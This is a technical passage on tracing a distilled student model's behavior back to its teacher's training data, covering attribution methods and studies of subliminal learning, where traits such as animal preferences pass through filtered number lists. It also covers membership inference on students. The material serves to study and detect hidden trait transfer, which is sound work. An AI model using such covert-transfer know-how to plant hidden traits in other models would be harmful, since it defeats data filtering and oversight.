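|---|---|---|
| Inverse-Hessian products | 1 million | 1 |
| Dot products between gradients | 1 trillion | 1 million |

The remaining work is three passes over data. The synthetic examples go once through the student and once through the teacher, and the teacher examples go once through the teacher. Each pass takes about as much compute as training on the same examples once. For a teacher with a billion weights and examples of 500 tokens, the trillion dot products alone would take about 670 times as much arithmetic as one such pass, and storing a million full gradients would take 4 petabytes.

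Step 4 doesn't need a separate gradient for each example. The dot product is the slope of the loss on $z$ along $w$, so the investigator can move the teacher's weights slightly along $w$ and record how much each example's loss changes.

The combined gradient shows that $z$ matters, but not which synthetic texts carried its effect. For a few high-scoring teacher examples, the investigator can identify those texts by computing $H_T^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$ and taking its dot product with the gradient of each synthetic example's log-probability. This requires one more inverse-Hessian product per teacher example and another pass over the synthetic data.

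Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the same linearity within one training stage. They show that a single backward pass through a training run can measure any weighted combination of queries (behaviors to explain). In a chain, the weights would be the values of $\tau$. No published experiment has run all four steps on a teacher and its student.

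### Differentiating the training steps

The inverse Hessians in steps 1 and 3 depend on the assumption that training stopped at a minimum. Unrolling, which Thrush and colleagues used to compute $\tau$, doesn't need this assumption because it differentiates the training updates.

Extra weight on $z$ pushes the model's weights slightly at each step that uses $z$. Every later step then alters that push, because the loss has a different gradient at the shifted weights. A step with learning rate $\eta_k$ and Hessian $H_k$ multiplies an existing shift by $I - \eta_k H_k$. When each of the $T$ steps uses all the data, the total is

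$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \eta_k\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k)$$

If the one-weight teacher starts at zero and trains for only two steps with a learning rate of 0.1, its slope reaches 0.267 and then 0.48, far short of the fully trained value of 1.333. Each unit of extra weight on the point (1,3) raises the slope by 0.3 in the first step and by 0.273 in the second. The second step also multiplies the first increase by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, which reduces it to 0.24. The influence is therefore 0.24 + 0.273 = 0.513, and the estimated effect of removing the point is −0.171. Rerunning the two steps with the point's weight set to zero changes the slope by −0.174. The Hessian formula, applied to the unfinished slope, estimates the change as −0.42.

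The sum needs the weights at every step, which is too much to store for a large model. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, the largest model to which exact unrolling had been applied had 300,000 parameters.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method from Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Over a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, an earlier shift in the parameters is multiplied by $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. Over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the shift almost disappears if the curvature is 1, but about 90% of it remains if the curvature is 0.01.

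For shifts that arise within the segment, $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$ replaces the $1/\sigma$ of the inverse Hessian. It behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$, so the length of training determines the damping. Researchers otherwise choose the damping by hand, and that choice changed the ranking of methods in Bao and colleagues' fact-tracing test.

When the same weights go through two training stages, the estimate for a first-stage example is the weight shift it causes by the end of the first stage, multiplied by the fraction of that shift that remains after the second. This suits a student that inherits its teacher's weights, because the estimate uses the actual learning rate and number of steps instead of a hypothetical proximity penalty. A student with separate weights still needs $C$ or $g$ to link it to the teacher.

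Bae and colleagues tested the two-stage version on image classifiers that trained on one dataset and then on another. They split RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits at five angles from 0 to 60 degrees, so that the first dataset had four of the angles and the second had the remaining one. They did the same with PACS, which contains images in several styles. Each method had to predict how the classifier would perform on test images from the second dataset after changes to the first. They scored the methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes when retraining a model on random subsets of its data. They used 100 subsets, each half the size of the original.

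SOURCE scores from a single run typically beat other methods' scores averaged over ten runs. In a second test on RotatedMNIST, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images, removed the training images with the highest scores for each, and retrained. Removing the images selected by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those selected by the other methods. Two of those methods, influence functions and TRAK, could not separate the training stages, so the researchers pooled the two datasets for them. The experiment covers a chain of two training stages, but no model in it generates data for another.

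### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom compute the unrolled derivative exactly by working backward:

- Start with the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final training state, which includes the weights and the optimizer's running averages.
- Load the state before the last update and the batch that the update used.
- Compute how the weight on each example in that batch affected the measurement through this update, and add it to the example's total.
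- Compute the gradient with respect to the earlier state, and repeat from there until the start of training.

The totals give the influence of every training example at once. Because the state includes Adam's running averages, the totals also reflect the choice of optimizer, which mattered so much to Thrush and colleagues.

The algorithm stores only about $\log T$ of the $T$ states and repeats parts of the run to recover the others, which takes about $T + T\log T$ training steps in total. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training. Quirke and colleagues added an option to their library, Bergson, that needs computation proportional to $T$ but stores about $\sqrt{T}$ states, or roughly 100 for a run of 10,000 steps.

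When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, against 0.25 for earlier methods. The match weakens as the removed share grows toward 20%. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 test passages and 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS |
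|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, which compresses gradients | 0.184 |

The setup follows Ilyas and Engstrom's, with the random choices of training held fixed. This favors MAGIC, since SOURCE estimates an average over runs, but the gap is still very large, and it is for only one training stage. If the errors in the two stages of a chain are independent, a weak method at either stage is enough to make the chained estimate unreliable.

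MAGIC needs a separate backward run for every query, so explaining thousands of test examples takes a lot of compute. A chain has only one query per stage: the target measurement for the student, and the $\tau$-weighted log-probability for the teacher. For a single query on the image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower.

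Long runs are the main obstacle. When *MathaMAGICal* differentiated all 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter model's training, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step on its way back. Compounded over the run, that is a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and standard 32-bit arithmetic stops at about $10^{38}$. The calculation failed to give a finite score for 44.7% of the data. Clipping the gradient made every score finite, but the scores then predicted retraining hardly better than chance. Short windows of the same model's training gave an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99, but with a 400-step window it fell to −0.08. (The longer windows also used smaller batches, so step count may not be the only cause.)

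The training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution, which leaves the earliest data without scores. An investigator who receives a finished teacher can't choose a smoother recipe.

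### Approximating the inverse Hessian

For most teachers, the investigator will have to fall back on an inverse Hessian at the final weights. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature from two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 34 million between them. Their eigenvectors give the directions of curvature, and a correction fits the amount of curvature along each direction to the data. The decomposition can be reused for every later query,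 but its simplifying assumptions are only roughly true, and more computing time does not reduce the error they cause.

Iterative solvers can be accurate but are slow. They start with a guess for $w$, multiply it by the damped Hessian, compare the product with $g$ and use the difference to correct the guess. They can take thousands of steps to reach the right answer, and stopping early is equivalent to adding damping. ASTRA, a 2025 algorithm by Wang and colleagues, starts from the EK-FAC answer and uses EK-FAC to scale each correction, which reduces the number of steps to a few hundred. On an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions, ASTRA raised the LDS from 0.25 to 0.6 with scores averaged over several models. Wang and colleagues also found that directions of low curvature, which slow solvers reach last and damping suppresses most, contribute a lot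 to accuracy. A chain needs only two inverse-Hessian products per behavior, so a few hundred extra steps for each add little to the total computation.

Gradient projection reduces storage. *TRAK*, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues, multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to produce a short vector. Dot products between these vectors equal those between the full gradients on average, so an investigator can store the vectors and reuse them for any number of queries. With 512 numbers per example, a million teacher examples take 2 gigabytes. Projection is of little use for explaining one behavior, since the fourth step can score each example and discard its gradient. It is worthwhile when a teacher has many students or a student has many behaviors to explain.

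A developer can also collect these vectors while the teacher trains, when the gradients are being computed anyway. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) stores projected gradients and curvature statistics during fine-tuning. This added 2.6% to the training time of a billion-parameter model, while the best setting of an earlier tool added 10.7%. At 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. On a small transformer, the two tools' scores were equally accurate, with an LDS of about 0.64. On a 160-million-parameter model, retraining results were too noisy to show whether any method was better. These runs trained only small adapters added to each model (LoRA), so the overhead for pretraining a teacher remains unknown.

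### Which method for which stage

| Method | What someone must have saved | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Starting weights and optimizer state, exact data order, code that reproduces the run | Fine-tuning of the student or the teacher |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints (six in most tests), learning rates, number of steps | Longer teacher training, and students with inherited weights |
| EK-FAC, with or without ASTRA | Final weights and training data | Either model when nothing else survives |

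The student is usually the easier half. The investigator often trained it, and its fine-tuning run is short enough for MAGIC to replay. For a pretrained teacher, EK-FAC with ASTRA or SOURCE is the realistic choice, unless the suspect data belong to the teacher's own fine-tuning. The investigator can mix methods because step 2 requires only the numbers $\tau$, but the mix affects which question the chain answers. *MathaMAGICal* found that MAGIC's rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with other seeds or batch sizes (correlations of at most 0.09), while patterns across whole kinds of data did. Scores from one student run are therefore a poor guide to which synthetic texts would matter in the next.

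When only the final weights are available, the teacher's training run can't be reconstructed. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each example, with further training as the reference. A chain that uses this measure describes how the teacher would now respond to more or less of $z$, rather than how $z$ affected the teacher during its original training.

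Bergson is an open-source package that includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, it handled models of up to 14 billion parameters with EK-FAC and 72 billion with plain gradient dot products. In the largest MAGIC example, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology. Removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence on a biosecurity test raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

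The package also has most of what step 2 requires. To trace behavior that only a judge can recognize, a user samples several replies per prompt, gives each a reward, and queries the reward-weighted log-probability. Researchers have used this method to find the fine-tuning data behind a model's broadly harmful answers, and filtering out those data reduced the harm about as much as a specialized classifier did. An investigator could use $\tau$ as the reward and the teacher as the model. But the loss subtracts the average reward of each prompt's replies, so with one reply per prompt every score would be zero, and the investigator would have to set the weights directly.

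### A teacher behind an API

If the teacher is available only through an API, outsiders cannot compute $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid u)$, even if the service reports log-probabilities. Steps 2 to 4 must then use a substitute model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitutes on the target model's own dataset, computed TRAK scores on them, and compared the scores with 50 retrained copies of the target.

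| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Another ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Simple fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| GPT-2 | Another GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | 3.7-million-parameter GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.104 |

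Architecture mattered more than size. Training the substitute to match the target's outputs brought the output probabilities closer but made no consistent difference to the LDS, which went from 0.169 to 0.167 for GPT-2. This counts against the shortcut of using the distilled student as the substitute for its own teacher, since two models can give similar answers and still have quite different gradients.

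*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives more reason to think a small model can stand in for a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and asked whether the datasets that helped a small model also helped the largest. The loss of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, accounted for 99% of the variation in the largest model's loss on general web text and 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, predicted the largest model's loss poorly on SQuAD and on the trivia test TriviaQA. These comparisons involve whole datasets, a much coarser change than removing one document. To study individual training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers, where substitutes 1,000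 times smaller than the target lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. Both scores are low, which partly explains why the drop is so small.

In both studies, the main comparisons use substitutes trained on the same data as the target, which an outsider can rarely arrange for a commercial teacher. If the substitute trained on other data, its gradient for $z$ may be large because the text is new to it, even though the teacher saw the same fact in many other documents and learned little from $z$. Its Hessian also measures how strongly the wrong data resists parameter changes. The score therefore estimates what adding $z$ would do to the substitute. It can suggest which documents to investigate, but it isn't evidence of what $z$ did to the teacher. Zhang and colleagues did find that GPT-2 before fine-tuning gave slightly better scores than the fine-tuned model (0.182 against 0.161), but that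 substitute had the target's exact architecture and starting weights, which an outsider wouldn't have.

A substitute can also bias the sum in step 2, because the teacher-side scores average to zero over the teacher's draws only if they are computed from the teacher itself. For example, the teacher might reply A with probability 0.6 while the substitute gives A a probability of 0.8. The substitute's scores for $z$ are then +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, which average −0.2 over the teacher's draws. With the original student-side scores of +2 and −1, the expected effect is 0.56 instead of 0.72. Adding 10 to both student-side scores changes the expected effect from 0.56 to −1.44.

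Subtracting the average student-side score first brings the result back to 0.72. With the real teacher, that subtraction affects only the noise, but with a substitute it also removes an error. It removes the error completely here because $z$ moves both models' logits by the same amount, but a substitute trained on other data may get that amount wrong. This correction extends published work, and no experiment has tested it.

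## When the synthetic examples look unrelated to the behavior

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes cases where a student model keeps praising owls even though its training set never mentions them. Reading the synthetic examples may therefore not show whether a chained estimate is right.

### A preference carried by numbers

In the main experiment, a teacher with a preference, such as a love of owls, continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that breaks the format or refers to the animal, then train a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When asked about its favorite animal, this copy shows that it has acquired the teacher's preference.

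*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a hidden preference for cats, it did so in 91.1%. A control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher did so in 2.9%, so neither the fine-tuning itself nor the number format caused the increase.

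Another control tests whether the signal is in the numbers themselves or in their order. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with smaller models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then drew every number in a new dataset independently at those frequencies. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B. Where frequencies carry the signal, reading any one list can't reveal it, because it exists only in the dataset as a whole.

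### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their theorem offers an explanation. Suppose teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs on the generation prompts. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta$. A student that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves by

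$$\Delta\phi = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^\top \Delta\phi = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the first equation as the core of the theorem. The student's step cannot oppose the teacher's, whatever the prompts. If the teacher took one gradient step on its own training loss, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trains on the teacher's data.

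This is one step of the chain for teacher probabilities. There, a student step moves the weights by $-\eta C\Delta$, where the cross-derivative $C$ contains one Jacobian from each model. At shared weights the two Jacobians are equal, and

$$-C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u J(u)^\top\big[\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big]J(u)$$

The middle matrix is a covariance matrix, so $-C$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top(-C)v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Li and colleagues derive the same structure for single examples and show that if the teacher takes one step on an example, the student's first step does not increase the student's loss on that example.

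If the Jacobians differ, the matrix is no longer symmetric and $\Delta^\top(-C)\Delta$ can be negative. If the models have different architectures, comparing their directions of movement is meaningless.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows both cases. Let $a$ be the model's preference for owls and $a + 2b$ its output on a number prompt. Both weights start at 0, and training on owl documents raises the teacher's $a$ to 1, so its number output becomes 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 and learns to output the same number moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.4$, so its preference for owls rises slightly. If the student's number output were instead $-a + 2b$, the student would stop at $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.4$, and its preference for owls would fall.

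The guarantee applies only to the teacher's training loss, so a target measurement that depends on some other combination of weights can move either way. The guarantee also covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured gradient alignment throughout the training of a small digit classifier and found that it stayed weakly but consistently positive and contributed causally to what the student learned.

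### Tests with trained teachers

Li and colleagues tested how shared starting weights affect this transfer, using handwritten digits. They trained a teacher to classify digits with ten outputs and left its extra outputs untrained. They then trained a student to match only those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly if it started from the teacher's initial weights, and 9.52%, about chance, if it did not. Noise images worked better than real digits, so choosing inputs that resembled the task would have weakened the transfer.

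Zhang and Chen traced a specific fault, the confusion of trousers with sandals. They started with a model that classified both digits and clothing, and trained a teacher from it on data with those two labels swapped. The student started from the same clean model and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a narrow network, the student made the swap 0.41 times as often as the teacher. In two convolutional networks, the fault did not transfer.

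To explain the difference, they estimate how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights a student could recover from the outputs it sees. This fraction is 0.2 in the owl example, about zero for the convolutional networks, and 0.45 for the narrow network with all 5,000 digit images. The standard errors are about 0.17, so the close match to 0.41 may be partly luck.

Tang and colleagues tested language models more thoroughly, using teachers that had acquired a preference for an animal through fine-tuning. They counted the students that favored their teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

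| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is much weaker without shared weights, but all of these counts are still far above chance. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reviews the literature and likewise concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, with decent evidence for transfer between different base models.

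When the students instead matched the teacher's probabilities on text that the students wrote themselves, those with different starting weights from the teacher did about as well as those with the same weights. This is partly because the probabilities can reveal the trait directly. The text never mentions bears, but the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability than usual, and the student learns to do the same. When training used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model.

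### Steering vectors and thinly spread scores

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied the transfer of preferences using steering vectors, which are directions that shift a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They computed one by giving a teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats" and averaging the difference between its activations with this prompt and with a neutral one. Removing that vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, with the prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer. When they added the vector to a model with no such prompt, the model produced numbers that transmitted the preference.

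The student learned a vector similar to the teacher's. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference. The training gradient had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector, so the effect built up over many examples.

Tracing only the synthetic examples with the highest student-side scores is therefore especially risky here. Suppose 10,000 examples have normally distributed scores $\tau$ and $s$, both with mean zero and with a correlation of 0.05. The sum of their products is then about five times its standard error, so the total effect is clear. Keeping only the 1% of examples with the highest $\tau$ leaves about 7% of the sum, and this remainder is only 1.3 times its own standard error. The combined gradient avoids this problem.

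Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested real student-side scores on three models, with three animals for each. For Qwen2.5-3B's preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens by EK-FAC score had the same effect as the full dataset. When they ranked entire lists of numbers rather than tokens, they needed the top 30%. The scores separated useful from useless data much less clearly for elephants, and in OLMo-3-7B the rankings of entire lists were nearly useless except for dogs. Comparing gradients by cosine, a simpler method, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

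Their best reference method used "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different favorite animals would write different numbers. These make up about 10% of the tokens. The signal can therefore be concentrated in certain tokens while spread over many examples, and averaging scores over an example may hide it. An investigator should compute $\tau$ for each token where possible. Identifying divergence tokens requires several alternative teachers, which an investigator seldom has.

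The scores also have to reflect how the student trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that transfer rises and then falls as the rank of the LoRA adapter (its number of independent directions) increases. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in language models with plain SGD. Tang and colleagues got transfer with SGD after raising the learning rate several hundredfold. They also got transfer without LoRA, though it was weaker.

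### Transfer to a different trait

A student may learn a different preference from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences from a category such as colors, then measured how training a student on that teacher's outputs changed the student's log-probabilities for all 30 answers. They arranged the results in a trait-transfer matrix, with a row for each teacher's preference and a column for each answer. For example, training on the outputs of a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

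The teacher's own preference gained more than any of the 29 alternatives in 222 of 900 cases, compared with about 30 expected if the gains had been random. Some other answer gained more in the remaining 678 cases, so transfer is specific but not very precise. Gains were also larger within groups of similar traits in all 30 settings tested.

In a chained estimate, one set of number lists can have high student-side scores for several target measurements. An investigator who notices that a student likes green and searches only for texts about green could miss the cause. Measuring a group of related answers would help find it.

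### Finding one teacher example through a student

Earlier work found evidence that individual teacher examples leave traces in a student. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. They trained many teachers, about half of them on the example, and distilled each into a student. They then compared a new student's output on the example with the outputs of students whose teachers were trained on it and students whose teachers were not.

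In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the teacher's pool contained 30,000 images and the student's contained 14,725 different ones, with near-duplicates removed. Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but it gave many examples almost no protection. For 5% of the examples, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records.

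This comes close to measuring a chained effect by brute force. The difference between the two groups of students' average outputs is the average effect of including one teacher example when both stages are rerun. It covers only the student's behavior on that same example, and the researchers did not compare it with influence estimates.

A second attack used only the teacher's predictions on the student's training images, without querying any model on the target example. For a photograph of a red parrot, predictions on ten of these images were enough to determine with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify them as birds. A search for bird pictures would have missed most of the evidence.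 However, the attack needed 4,000 trained models for calibration and was weak on most examples.

The teacher's uncertainty also affected how much students revealed about its training data. Students trained on images from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, revealed more than students trained on CIFAR-10 images. The teacher was less certain about the unfamiliar images, and its predictions on them contained more information. This agrees with the cross-derivative, which gives more weight to uncertain predictions.

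### Traits from data and traits from prompts

A chained estimate credits the teacher's training data, but many teachers in these experiments got their preference from a system prompt. Experiments with those teachers show how a trait passes from the teacher's outputs to the student, but not that any of the teacher's training examples caused the trait.

| Work | Source of the teacher's trait | Part of the chain tested |
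|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Single training examples | Both stages |
| Li and colleagues, digits | Training data as a whole | Both stages |
| Zhang and Chen | Swapped labels in training data | Both stages |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Both stages |
| Weckbecker and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and a system prompt | Student-side scores |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt, with one check on a fine-tuned teacher | Generation and student training |
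| Zhao and Zhong | System prompt | Generation and student training |

The best evidence on teacher data for language models comes from an experiment by Tang and colleagues with invented documents that describe bears as people's favorite animal. They removed the statements of preference from a growing share of the documents, each time retraining the teacher and distilling a new student from it. Transfer to the student fell steadily and became negligible once all the statements were gone. The experiment tests the whole chain by retraining for a group of documents, but nobody computed influence scores to compare with the result.

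*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that, for prompted teachers, no other system prompt fits the data as well as the one that generated them, on average over unfiltered samples. In 18 of 20 attempts, the paper's search method recovered a readable prompt that named the right animal. It sometimes succeeded even with data that had not changed the student's preference. A dataset can therefore be traced to its source even when it does not pass on the trait. How much the prompt itself contributed is a separate question, discussed in the next section.

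### Shortlisting by similarity

To save computation, investigators often use text similarity to shortlist candidates before computing influence, as Bao and colleagues did in their fortune-cookie study. In subliminal learning, searching the synthetic data for texts about the behavior finds nothing, because the filter has already removed them. Searching the teacher's data for texts that resemble the synthetic examples also fails, because it would match lists of numbers with other lists of numbers and discard the documents about bears.

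Comparing the behavior directly with the teacher's data would have found those documents but not shown which ones mattered. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the beginning, the documents resembled the behavior just as closely and the teacher's preference for bears stayed about as strong, but the student acquired much less of that preference.

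Similarity search is better suited to tracing facts than preferences or habits. A model can hardly learn an obscure person's birthplace from text that never mentions the person, and few documents contain the name. When Thrush and colleagues trained a generator to teach a student a 32-character identifier, the generator learned to write the identifier itself. For names, dates and quotations, a shortlist of similar documents will often contain the source. Preferences and habits have no such rare string to search for, and many texts can each affect them slightly.

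An investigator can find out which situation applies by removing the similar synthetic examples, retraining the student and comparing the result with removing the same number at random. If the behavior disappears only when the similar examples are removed, those examples were transmitting it. If it persists in both cases, the investigator can train another student from different starting weights. A sharp drop in the behavior would suggest that the signal depends on shared starting weights, since the new student should still learn a plainly stated fact.

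On the teacher's side, the investigator can check a shortlist by also scoring a random sample of the documents left out. Suppose the shortlist contains 10,000 of a million documents, and the sampled documents have, on average, a fiftieth of the influence of the shortlisted ones. The 990,000 excluded documents would still have about twice as much total influence as the shortlist.

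## Dividing credit among teacher data, prompts and filters

The chained estimate described so far is for fixed generation prompts and a student that trains on everything the teacher writes. Most developers tune their prompts and discard some of the outputs, and both choices also shape the student's behavior. The formula can include them as further inputs, each with its own influence. Dividing credit among the inputs is harder because it requires a rule for sharing gains that the inputs produce only in combination.

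### Outputs that pass a filter

Suppose a filter accepts output $x$ with probability $a(x)$, which is 0 or 1 if the filter always makes the same decision about the same text. The accepted replies to prompt $u$ follow the distribution

$$q_\theta(x\mid u) = \frac{p_\theta(x\mid u)\,a(x)}{Z_\theta(u)}, \qquad Z_\theta(u) = \sum_x p_\theta(x\mid u)\,a(x)$$

$Z_\theta(u)$ is the acceptance rate, the share of the teacher's replies to $u$ that pass the filter. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the yes-or-no version as a training target for a model that writes mathematical proofs, with a proof checker as the filter. They note that filtering leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted replies unchanged.

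The student trains on samples from $q_\theta$, so the chain needs the gradient of $\log q_\theta$ in place of $\log p_\theta$. The term $\log a(x)$ does not depend on the teacher's weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x\mid u) = \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid u) - \nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(u)$$

The rule $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ gives the last term:

$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(u) = \frac{1}{Z_\theta(u)}\sum_{x'} a(x')\,p_\theta(x'\mid u)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x'\mid u) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x'\mid u)\big]$$

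This is the average gradient over the accepted replies. The teacher-side score needs the same centering:

$$s_a(z,x) = s(z,x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q_\theta}\big[s(z,x')\big]$$

In the earlier example, the teacher replies A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The teacher-side scores are +0.4 and −0.6, and the student-side scores are +2 and −1. Suppose a filter accepts every A and half of the B's. Three quarters of the accepted replies are then A's, and their average teacher-side score is 0.15 instead of zero. Subtracting this average centers the scores at +0.25 for A and −0.75 for B, so the effect of $z$ is $0.75 \times 2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times (-1) \times (-0.75) = 0.5625$ per accepted example. Without centering, it would be 0.75, which is a third too high. If the filter rejected every B, the training set would consist of A's whatever the teacher had learned from $z$. The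 centered formula correctly gives zero in that case, while the uncentered one gives 0.8.

Centering is correct if the developer keeps generating until each prompt has a set number of accepted replies. If the developer instead generates ten replies and keeps those that pass the filter, $z$ can change the size of the training set as well as its contents. Rejected replies then have no effect on the student, and the uncentered score is correct.

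| What the developer holds fixed | Teacher-side score to use |
|---|---|
| Number of generated replies | $s$, without centering |
| Number of accepted replies per prompt | $s$ minus its average over that prompt's accepted replies |
| Total number of accepted replies | $s$ minus its average over all accepted replies |

The OpenThoughts filter tests, which fixed the number of passing answers, belong in the last row. If the student reached a minimum on the synthetic examples alone, its influence scores add up to zero, so the correction in that row has no effect, though the correction for each prompt still matters.

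In the four-step computation, an investigator can make the same correction by subtracting the average $\tau$ of each prompt's accepted replies. Subtracting a baseline only reduces noise when the teacher is unfiltered, but here it also removes an error. With $K$ accepted replies to a prompt, the result is too small by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, which the investigator can correct by dividing by that factor. If $K$ is 1, the investigator has to generate more replies to estimate the average. This treatment of filters extends published work, and no retraining experiment has tested it.

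### Filters with training data of their own

Many filters are themselves trained models, such as classifiers that predict text quality. Let $\psi$ be such a filter's weights, $f$ one of its training examples, $\ell_F$ its training loss and $H_F$ its Hessian. Extra weight on $f$ changes which outputs pass, and the same reasoning gives a filter-side score:

$$s_F(f,x) = -\Big(\nabla_\psi \log a_\psi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_\psi\log a_\psi(x')\big]\Big)^\top H_F^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi\ell_F(f)$$

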